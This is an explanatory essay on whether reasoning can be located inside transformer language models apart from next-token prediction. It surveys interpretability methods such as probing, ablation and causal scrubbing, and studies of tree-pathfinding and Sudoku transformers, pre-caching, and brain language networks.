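# Can reasoning be located inside a language model, apart from next-token prediction?

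## What the question asks and what would answer it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers feed the network text from the web and adjust its parameters so that the piece that actually follows gets a higher probability. The trained model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". It can also continue "2 * 3 + 1 =" with "7", and unless it has memorised that answer, it needs an intermediate result, 6, that is not in the prompt. The term "reasoning-like computation" covers any answer that requires such unstated intermediate results. It describes the task and does not imply that the model understands anything.

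Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know whether particular layers, neurons or directions inside the model carry out those intermediate steps, and whether these parts differ from the ones that continue ordinary text. The answer depends partly on the network's architecture, which allows less separation between parts than one might guess.

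### From tokens to a prediction

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token:

$$\log P(\text{text})=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

where $w_k$ is the token at position $k$ and $w_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

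Pretraining maximises this quantity over a corpus, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. "Next-token prediction" can therefore mean either the training objective or what the model does each time it scores the candidates for the next token.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, the token's input embedding. The vector is long. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, work with a model called Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for every token. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update is

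$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before a layer takes it in.)

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix "value" vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that separate learned parameters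 determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes. An MLP, by contrast, transforms each position's vector separately.

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. A standard transformer therefore cannot contain a reasoning module that communicates through separate connections. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the same vector whether those outputs contribute to a step of arithmetic or to a comma.

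After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column in the matrix. Because the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, the logit is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to calculate how much each attention block raised or lowered a given token's logit.

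Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it to predict the next one. Such a model can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". This direct path is also in every full-sized transformer, and it is the closest thing in the architecture to a part that only continues text. Grammar, facts and arithmetic all need the layers between embedding and unembedding, which reasoning and text continuation have to share.

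### Embedding space, and a vector with three coordinates

People use "embedding space" in two senses. In the narrow sense it is the space of input embeddings, the vectors in the lookup table. In the wide sense it is the vector space of the residual stream at every layer. Usage is loose, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* applies "token embedding space" to the output side, where the unembedding produces its scores. The wide sense is the useful one for a question about reasoning, because the residual stream can hold the intermediate result of a particular problem, whereas a token's input embedding is the same in every sentence. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word "embedding" for residual-stream vectors partly because they believe that the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens.

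Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates and the vocabulary only two words, "Bob" and "the". At some intermediate layer the vector is (2, 1, 5). The unembedding takes the first coordinate as the score for "Bob" and the second as the score for "the", and ignores the third. If the network stopped here, softmax would give "Bob" a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, and "the" about 27%. Changing the 5 to 0 or 500 would not change these probabilities.

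Later parts of the network can still use the third coordinate, though. For example, a later MLP could multiply it by 0.4 and add the product to the second coordinate. The vector would become (2, 3, 5), and "the" would now have the 73% probability. Or an attention head at the next position could copy the 5 into that position's vector, where it would affect the prediction of the word after next but not the next word. So the third coordinate may determine this prediction or a later one, even though it has no direct effect on this one. A coordinate of this kind could hold a partial result, such as the 6 in the sum above.

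Real models have something like the third coordinate, though it is less tidy. When Elhage and colleagues analysed the input embeddings and unembeddings of large models, they found both concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for layers to store information for one another. The same work raises two complications. First, the axes have no special status, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that acts on it would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually look for directions or subspaces (sets of directions, whose rank is the number of independent ones) rather than single coordinates. Second, the free space is crowded. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream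 as it has dimensions. Directions that serve different purposes probably overlap, so researchers who remove one have to test whether they also disturbed others.

### What "separately" can mean

The claim that a model reasons separately from next-token prediction may be a claim about content, namely that the residual stream holds something other than the next word, such as the 5 in the example. This claim is modest, because the same heads and MLPs that produce a vector holding an unstated partial result could also handle commas and verb endings.

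The claim that reasoning can be located may mean that one could remove the parts of the model that do the reasoning and leave ordinary text continuation intact, or the reverse. This is a much stronger claim, and most of the experimental work addresses it in some form.

Or it may be a claim about origin, that the capacity to reason came from something other than the next-token objective. For a purely pretrained model this is false by construction, because that objective is the only one it was trained on. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes how pretraining compares each predicted token with the one that actually occurred and passes the error back through the network to update its parameters. If the model contains a mechanism for arithmetic, that mechanism arose because it lowered the error on some token, just as a mechanism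 for verb agreement did.

Few of the models that people use are purely pretrained, however. Developers commonly fine-tune them on chosen tasks or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that reach a correct final answer. Mahowald and colleagues observe that people often credit language models in general with abilities such as inferring what others believe, based on results from fine-tuned models. Finding a mechanism in a model trained with reinforcement learning does not show whether that training created the mechanism or made the model use one from pretraining more often.

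### The precedent in the human brain

The claim about parts is modeled on neuroscience. Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. Someone with it makes "are" agree with "keys" even when six words separate them, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" even though "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is the use of language in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning. A model can have formal competence without functional competence even for a single construction. For example, it may handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but fail to infer from the syntax being better that the semantics is better too.

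In people, the division corresponds to anatomy. A network of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language to a stroke or brain degeneration, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Patients with semantic dementia show the reverse pattern. They can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, so they struggle to say what colour a pumpkin is, even when the test uses pictures.

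Logic was less studied until Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested induction and deduction in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. They scanned 29 adults, at least 17 on each task. For induction, participants guessed the rule that turns one list of numbers into another (for example, [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]). In the control condition, they applied a rule they had been told. For deduction, they judged harder and easier forms of syllogism. A third task used puzzles made of geometric patterns. Reading sentences instead of nonwords raised activity in the language network by 1.55 percentage points of signal. Inducing a rule raised it by 0.26 points, a small but statistically reliable amount, and the harder puzzles and syllogisms had no detectable effect.

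Both easy and hard syllogisms activated the language network about as strongly as ordinary sentences, because people have to read a written argument to judge it. Only the comparison between hard and easy syllogisms isolates the deduction, and this detail of the design also applies to language models.

The other half of the study tested two men with severe aphasia, whose grammatical comprehension was at or near chance. One worked out 19 of 25 list rules and the other 39 of 40, in line with healthy controls, and both scored well above the average for their age on pattern puzzles. Two patients is a small sample, though people with such severe impairment are rare. The verbal syllogisms were unsuitable for them, so the only patient evidence on deduction comes from the pattern puzzles, which also involve induction.

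Different kinds of reasoning engaged different brain areas. Induction and the pattern puzzles engaged the Multiple Demand network, a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task, while the syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas. A separate preprint from Kean's group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a frontal network that responds to deduction, induction, pattern puzzles, multiplication and division, and is distinct from both the language and Multiple Demand networks. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence by mapping reasoning scores onto the site of brain damage in a large sample of patients with injuries on one side of the brain.

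Some papers question the separation of language and thought. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, find that the literature on arithmetic mostly supports dissociation, but they also cite experiments in which the structure of an arithmetic expression primes people for a sentence of similar structure, which suggests that the two systems share something. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that patients who have lost one capacity and kept another do not show that language and thought develop as separate entities. That seems right, and Kean and colleagues leave open what part language plays in learning to reason. But the objection does not affect the claim that the two are separate in the adult brain, because separate parts can have a common origin, as any parts of a pretrained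 model plainly do.

Mahowald and colleagues drew on the brain to conjecture that models that use language as people do would probably need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. They argued that next-word prediction had given models near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Developers could build in separate modules, or create conditions in which modules emerge during training. The failures they cited, such as multiplying large numbers, are those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are now out of date, but the conjecture does not depend on them, and later work has tested it directly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for the distinction inside the network, and Kisako and colleagues ask whether a modular organisation like the brain's arises from the statistics of text with no architectural pressure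 towards it. Such an organisation need not arise, and Mahowald and colleagues themselves grant that a system without modules could in principle behave just like one that has them.

### Reasoning measured by an answer token

Experiments on language models usually need the model to output a token, whereas a brain scanner can record a person who thinks without speaking. Kean and Boix-Adsera, who look for a low-dimensional subspace that supports logic, tell the model to answer 1 if a syllogism is valid and 2 if it is not, then score the first character it generates. Kisako and colleagues also evaluate only the first token of each answer, for both arithmetic and grammar.

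The ordinary side of the comparison also consists of next-token predictions. To test whether an intervention has damaged the model's general handling of text, Kean and Boix-Adsera run the model over more than 90 words of an encyclopaedia-style passage. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and unaltered models' predictions, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. Such experiments therefore compare two kinds of next-token prediction, one of which requires an inference to get the right token.

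There is no sharp line between predictions that require reasoning and those that don't. To continue "The keys on the cabinet" correctly, a model has to work out that the subject is "keys", not the nearer "cabinet", which the prompt does not state. Researchers draw the line by choosing tasks, so a finding that reasoning is separable can be no more reliable than that choice. If every logic problem ends in a digit and every control task in a word, a part of the network that only prepares digits for output will look like a part that reasons. Better experiments therefore keep the answer format the same across tasks, or vary it while keeping the problem the same.

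### From decodable to doubly dissociated

Claims that some part of a model does the reasoning rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. At the weak end, researchers show only that a piece of information can be decoded from the model. They record the residual stream on many prompts and train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the information from the recorded vectors. If a probe can recover the partial result 6 from the vectors for "2 * 3 + 1 =", the vectors contain it, but later parts of the network may not use it. Kean and Boix-Adsera note that neuroscientists also learned from brain recordings that one can often decode information from a system that does not use it.

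To show that a model causally uses a piece of information, experimenters have to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, save an internal value from one run and put it in place of the corresponding value in the other. For example, they could take the value that seems to encode 8 during "2 * 4 + 1 =" and insert it while the model works on "2 * 3 + 1 =". If the answer changes from 7 to 9, the later layers were using that value as the result of the multiplication. Ablation is a blunter method. It removes a component, or replaces its activity with something uninformative, such as its average over unrelated text, to see what the model can no longer do. The average is usually a safer replacement than zero, because the later layers may never receive zero in normal operation and could fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

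A model may use a part that contributes only a little to the task. To test sufficiency, researchers reverse the intervention by keeping the part intact, disrupting everything else, and checking whether the model can still do the task. Kisako and colleagues use this test to look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections. They pair each clean input with a corrupted one that has a different correct answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". They run the model on the clean input while replacing the activity on every connection outside the candidate circuit with activity from the corrupted run, then measure how much of the model's preference for "are" over "is" remains. When researchers apply the test to a single layer, however, everything before that layer has run as usual, so a subspace that passes may contain the means of solving the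 problem or only the solution.

For a part of the model to be selectively necessary for reasoning, removing it must damage reasoning and spare other abilities. Sparing other abilities matters because removing the input embeddings, for example, would abolish reasoning along with everything else. A selective loss could still occur just because reasoning was the harder task, since the harder task may fail first under mild damage of any kind.

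Neuropsychologists deal with that explanation by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only the first task and removing part B harms only the second. Differences in difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern, because the easier task would never be the only one to fail. Global aphasia and semantic dementia together come close to a double dissociation between language and world knowledge. In a language model, the two parts should also be roughly similar in size. Otherwise B may be most of the network, and removing it would harm almost any task. The separation could never be total, because both tasks start at the same input embeddings, pass through the same residual stream at every intermediate step, and end at the same unembedding. A double dissociation can therefore show only that the two tasks depend on different components or directions somewhere along that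 shared path.

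## What training on next-token prediction can produce

Pretraining scores a model on the next token at every position of a text, but it can also train the vector at each position to hold information that helps predict later tokens. This happens because later positions read earlier ones through attention. The error from any later prediction that draws on a vector passes back through the attention heads, and training adjusts the computations that produced that vector.

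Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by treating the model as if it had a separate copy of its parameters at each position. If $\theta_i$ is the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the gradient that drives training is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the model's prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j>i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve its predictions at later positions, even if the change doesn't help it predict the token right after $i$.

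### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The terms with $j>i$ allow a model to prepare for later tokens, but useful information can also reach later positions without them. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model needs to represent the subject as plural to predict "are". The same information helps again if "they" comes up ten words later, though the model would have computed it for "are" anyway. Wu and colleagues call information reused in this way breadcrumbs. Under their alternative hypothesis, pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the next token and useful only later.

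The difference bears on whether a model has separate parts. If only breadcrumbs occur, everything a model computes helps it predict some immediate next token. Pre-caching would mean that the model uses part of its capacity for computation unrelated to the next token.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues train "myopic" models, deleting the terms with $j>i$. They do this by treating the earlier vectors as constants whenever a later position reads them. A myopic model can still read everything at the earlier positions, but training never adjusts an earlier vector to help a later position. The myopia gap, which is how much worse a myopic model performs than an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

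The first experiment used a task designed to be very hard without pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. If it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, although that value never enters the answer at position $n$. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once in its last layer. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003. Myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

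A linear probe recovered the sine from the vector at position $n$ after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. Ordinary models stored the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, and at that rate about 90% of the stored values went unused.

The result was different on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch and measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct token. The ordinary model scored 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier positions 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered cross-entropy by 2.05 in the ordinary model and 1.93 in the myopic one. They also trained a model that took its past vectors from the frozen ordinary model and optimised only the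 present prediction. It scored 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so optimising for future tokens as well had made the ordinary model's present predictions very little worse. At this scale, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier positions contribute.

In the Pythia models, however, which Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened steadily from 70 million upward. Two features of the experiment make this trend less certain. The runs started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to retrain a model that relies on pre-cached features. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which left little to prepare for and may have made the gap too small. Later findings in much larger models, such as a model planning rhyme words before it writes the line, suggest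 that pre-caching increases with scale.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to multiply numbers, and found signs that pre-caching lets a model do useful computation at filler tokens, which carry no information of their own. In such a case, the position of a computation is weak evidence of which token it helps predict.

### Word statistics and context

Pre-caching is about when a model computes something. Theorists have also asked whether different components come to handle different kinds of prediction during training, without being designed to.

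Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, use the example "Anna gives a book to". "The" is a likely next word because it often follows "to" in English. But if the text has already mentioned Bob, "Bob" may be the better guess, even though "to Bob" is a rare pair. The example is adapted, with different names, from Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They use "distributional association" for a prediction that depends only on the last token, and "in-context reasoning" for one that depends on several tokens that may be far apart. This is a weak sense of "reasoning", since the model only has to find the right name and copy it.

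To study the two together, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. Each sequence has its own correct answer, which tends to follow a fixed trigger token. Half the time, though, the trigger is followed by a generic token that is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. The generic token corresponds to "the" and the answer to "Bob".

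The full model gave the generic token a probability of about one half, which is right for this data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the association between the trigger and the generic token. The attention head in the second layer attended only to places where the correct answer, not the generic token, followed the trigger.

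Half of this division is built into the architecture, since no feed-forward layer could find "Bob" by itself. Attention could have learned "the", however, and Chen and colleagues trace why the feed-forward layer learns it instead to the first step of training, in a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The final token is always the trigger, so the feed-forward layer receives the same signal repeatedly and needs only a few examples to learn the generic token. Untrained attention spreads its weight evenly over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal by a factor of about $N$, the size of the vocabulary, so attention would need on the order of $N$ examples to learn the association reliably. By then the feed-forward layer has already learned it, and a further theorem shows that the next update moves attention towards the correct answers and away from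 the generic token.

In a model without feed-forward layers, attention has to store both kinds of prediction. Chen and colleagues find that the value matrix, which determines what information a head passes on, then stores the generic token in a rank-one subspace. Deleting that single direction, along which the matrix acts most weakly, leaves a model that predicts the correct answer. They prove this for two possible answers and moderate noise. Training can therefore separate the two kinds of prediction even within one matrix, though by direction instead of by layer.

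A theorem about the first step of training says little about where training ends. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang extend the analysis to convergence on a slightly different version of the task. In the version without noise, they switch the feed-forward layer off and give attention one adjustable number $\lambda_q$ for each trigger $q$. Attention then responds only to tokens that follow the trigger, and the logit of the correct answer $y$ is

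$$\xi_y=\lambda_q\,C_{q,y}$$

where $C_{q,y}$ counts how often $y$ has followed $q$ in the sequence. Every other token has a logit of zero. As training raises $\lambda_q$, the loss shrinks exponentially. The trained model can also copy words that never served as answers in training, because it relies on where the trigger stands and not on which word comes after it. With noise, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang report the division that Chen and colleagues saw, in which the feed-forward layer comes to predict the generic token and attention the true answer.

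The result depends on restricting the attention matrix to this form. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang construct a case in which ordinary gradient descent on the full matrix converges to a different direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 to the restricted solution. They prove that a model with a clean division exists and that training can find it within a restricted family of models, but unrestricted training may find a model with a less clean division.

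### Truncating feed-forward weights in pretrained models

Chen and colleagues look for the same division in real language models by applying a technique called LASER to feed-forward weights. LASER replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly and discards the rest. If the feed-forward weights hold word statistics that compete with the context, truncating them should make the model more likely to give the answer that the context supports.

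Truncation had a similar effect in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as in the small model. After "Madrid is located in", it cut the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the full model gave the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the", and the truncated model gave it 12.3 times. The order of learning also matched. Pythia-1B was predicting "the" after about 10 training steps but began to favour the right name only after about 2,000.

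In the Madrid example, the full model wrote that Madrid is located in the north of Spain, and the truncated model wrote that it is located in Spain. Both continuations place Madrid in Spain, so truncation changed which sentence the model wrote but may not have changed what it could infer. Chen and colleagues count this example as in-context reasoning because the answer combines a subject with a relation, but they grant that it could also be called a stored association.

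A better test is GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Chen and colleagues gave each model one to eight worked examples in the prompt and measured the percentage of problems it solved before and after truncation.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
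| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped with one or two examples and hurt with four or eight. If the discarded weights had held only competing word statistics, removing them should not have hurt when there were more examples, so they probably also contributed something the problems require. The gain with one example may also have another explanation, since a model that has seen a single worked solution may fail for reasons other than faulty reasoning. These larger models show only a tendency toward the clean split found in the two-layer model.

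### A transformer that finds paths in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model on a task that takes several steps, whereas copying a name from context takes one. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree as (parent, child) pairs, then names a goal and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has to determine which branch leads to the goal before it can choose the first node, and it cannot write out intermediate steps. The transformer has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, with one attention head each. It produced the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

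Suppose the path runs from 3 to 8 to 5 to 12. The goal is 12, the root is 3, and the correct first output is 8. The model works backwards from the goal:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent into the position of its child, so that the vector at the child's position now holds the whole edge. The head also copies the goal, 12, to the final position.
2. In the second layer, the head at the final position looks for the edge that ends in 12 and copies its parent, 5.
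3. In the third layer, the head looks for the edge that ends in 5 and copies 8. The fourth layer does the same with 8 and reaches the root, 3.
4. The final position now holds the chain from the goal up to the root, and the model outputs the node just below the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that move up an edge in this way "deduction heads." The first layer assembles the edges, so a six-layer model can climb at most five levels at the final position.

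Their main evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a more demanding relative of activation patching. According to their account, the head in layer $\ell$ contributes exactly one piece of information, the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. They therefore replace the head's output with its output on a different tree that happens to have the same node in that place. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference, however much the trees differ otherwise. They score it as

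$$L_{\text{CS}}=\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

where the three losses are those of the model after the swap, of uniform guessing, and of the intact model. The score is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing. For paths of up to five edges it was close to 1.

For longer paths, the model also uses certain positions, called "register tokens", as scratch space. These include commas and tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. At these positions it climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, and it later merges the pieces of path at the final position. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at the register tokens with those from another tree, predictions stayed the same for paths of up to four edges, hardly changed for five, and got clearly worse for longer ones. A comma's vector here holds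 part of the solution to a problem that the model will answer many tokens later, which is the kind of storage that pre-caching describes.

The model also has a cruder fallback method. In the last two layers, each edge that a head attends to lowers the child's score and raises the parent's. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel, but leaves have no children, so their scores are only lowered. The heads ignore edges that start at the current node, so its children avoid this reduction, and those with children of their own end up with higher scores. This amounts to an informed guess that the path probably continues through a node that has children. The same heads act as deduction heads when the goal is the right distance away, so the label "reasoning component" would fit the head in layer 5 only for some trees.

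Transformers in general are not limited to one level per layer. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* that if every position combines facts in parallel, $L$ attention layers can chain between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps in one pass, which is between 31 and 121 for six layers. This assumes that the vectors have room for all the partial results and that attention passes them on by a fixed set of rules. These are bounds on what is possible, and trained models may fall well short of them.

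### A transformer that solves Sudoku

The tree model mixes deduction and guessing in the same heads. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes a Sudoku model that comes closer to separating solving a problem from choosing the next token. It is an eight-layer transformer trained on a solver program's moves for 2.7 million puzzles, with each token placing one digit in one cell. The model completed 97.5% of unseen grids correctly. Its training loss ignored the clues at the start of each puzzle and counted only the tokens after them, so the model learned whatever it computes while reading the clues because it helped with later predictions.

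Kniazev and Fijalkow first examined how the model represents the board. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. This fits the rules, since a digit can go in a cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it. They then overwrote the three relevant directions to indicate that the digit was already present. At layer 4, this lowered the logit of the correct move by about 25, from an initial 17, and changed the model's top choice in nearly every case.

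In that intervention, overwriting a direction that represents a rule may lower a move's score directly as well as through later layers, because the unembedding vectors of moves that share a digit and a row, column or box also resemble one another. In this model, the directions for the puzzle's state and for the output partly overlap.

The attention heads in the middle layers apply the rules. Many concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the scores of digits already present there and raising the scores of absent ones. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of one such head with its average, the logits of illegal moves in that head's area rose by 0.9 to 1.7, while those of illegal moves in a comparable area fell slightly.

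They traced the simplest kind of deduction to the end, which is filling in a "naked single", an empty cell for which only one digit remains possible. Just before the final feed-forward layer, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine digits in 98.77% of cases. They credit the middle layers with this ranking, although the measurement also includes the last layer's attention heads. The final feed-forward layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell becomes a naked single, with one or two neurons for every cell. When such a neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. This makes the model likely to fill in that cell next, without changing how the cell's digits are ranked.

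To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and disabled the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. In that cell, the correct digit's logit dropped by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. In the other cell, the correct digit's logit rose by 0.66, so the drop was specific to the targeted cell, as their account predicts.

For the choice of digit, it is fair to say that the earlier layers reason and the last one only picks the next token. But the model also has to predict which cells the solver might fill next, because the solver that produced the training text lists naked singles before anything else, in random order. The 91 neurons identify these cells by detecting that eight of the nine digits are impossible for a cell, which is itself a conclusion about the puzzle. The last step of choosing the token therefore also involves some inference. The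 analysis covers only naked singles, and other moves, such as guesses that the solver later takes back, may work differently.

### A pre-registered test of what training encodes

Both models encode intermediate results that their tasks require. A stronger hypothesis is that a model encodes a feature only if the feature helps it predict the next token. If that were true, researchers could use the training data to determine in advance what to look for inside a model and what to rule out.

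In 2026 one researcher tested the hypothesis that a feature is present in the residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The tests used transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters and seven kinds of data. For two of the seven, the researcher published numerical predictions before training the models, making it impossible to adjust the predictions later.

One of the two was a maze. The next step of a path depends on the current cell and the goal, not the starting cell. Under the hypothesis, a probe for the starting cell should therefore have been at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.15, with an accuracy of 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one. The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention heads that copy input tokens forward even when they aren't needed. Under the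 weaker hypothesis, a feature that the model would have to calculate but doesn't need should still be absent.

The next test used web-server logs. As the revised hypothesis predicted, the model retained the size of the first response in a session. But it also encoded a running count of large responses, which it supposedly did not need and could not have copied from any single token. Even after a control for position in the session, the probe beat its untrained baseline by 0.22, again above the limit of 0.10. In the maze, a distance measure that should have been present was missing.

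This is a small informal study, and the researcher makes no claim about large models. The probe accuracies are modest, and the maze probe does not show that the model used the starting cell. It is also hard to establish that information is not required. A running count, for example, could slightly improve the next prediction or help with later ones, which the hypothesis did not account for. The starting cell of a maze is harder to explain this way, so it seems that models also carry information with no clear function.

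### What changes with scale

The small models show that next-token training can produce a multi-step procedure with parts that researchers can identify and disable. They cannot show whether such parts are separate from those that continue ordinary text, because the tree and Sudoku models were not trained on ordinary text and have no parts that handle features of it such as verb agreement.

They also have ample capacity for their tasks. The final feed-forward layer of the Sudoku model has 3,456 neurons for a board of 81 cells, enough to reserve one or two for each cell. A large language model has to handle far more situations, and the crowding that Elhage and colleagues describe makes it less likely that each function has its own neurons or directions. The tree model's input was also unusually convenient. Brinkmann and colleagues gave each node one token for its role as a parent and another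 for its role as a child, and they analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

Causal scrubbing is the strongest test, but also the hardest to apply to questions in ordinary English. Brinkmann and colleagues knew every intermediate result that a solution could involve, so they could generate any number of trees that shared one ancestor of the goal and differed in everything else. With English questions, researchers have to guess the intermediate results before they can construct pairs of questions that match in the same way.

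## Reading reasoning steps from hidden states with probes

Probes are much easier to apply than causal scrubbing. They require only the model's hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at a chosen layer and position) and a label for each prompt, such as a partial result or whether a conclusion follows. The method works for questions in ordinary English and often gives high scores, but the source of a high score is hard to identify.

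### Training and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is usually a logistic regression:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but leaves the language model alone. The procedure in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is typical. It fits one classifier per layer on 80% of the recorded vectors and measures accuracy on the other 20%. Its targets include how many brackets are still open and whether a step in a word problem adds, subtracts or multiplies.

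Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the target is a number, researchers fit a linear regression and report $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the regression explains.

If the third coordinate of the earlier vector (2, 1, 5) holds a partial result, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads off the 5 without error. The probe would work just as well if no later layer used that coordinate.

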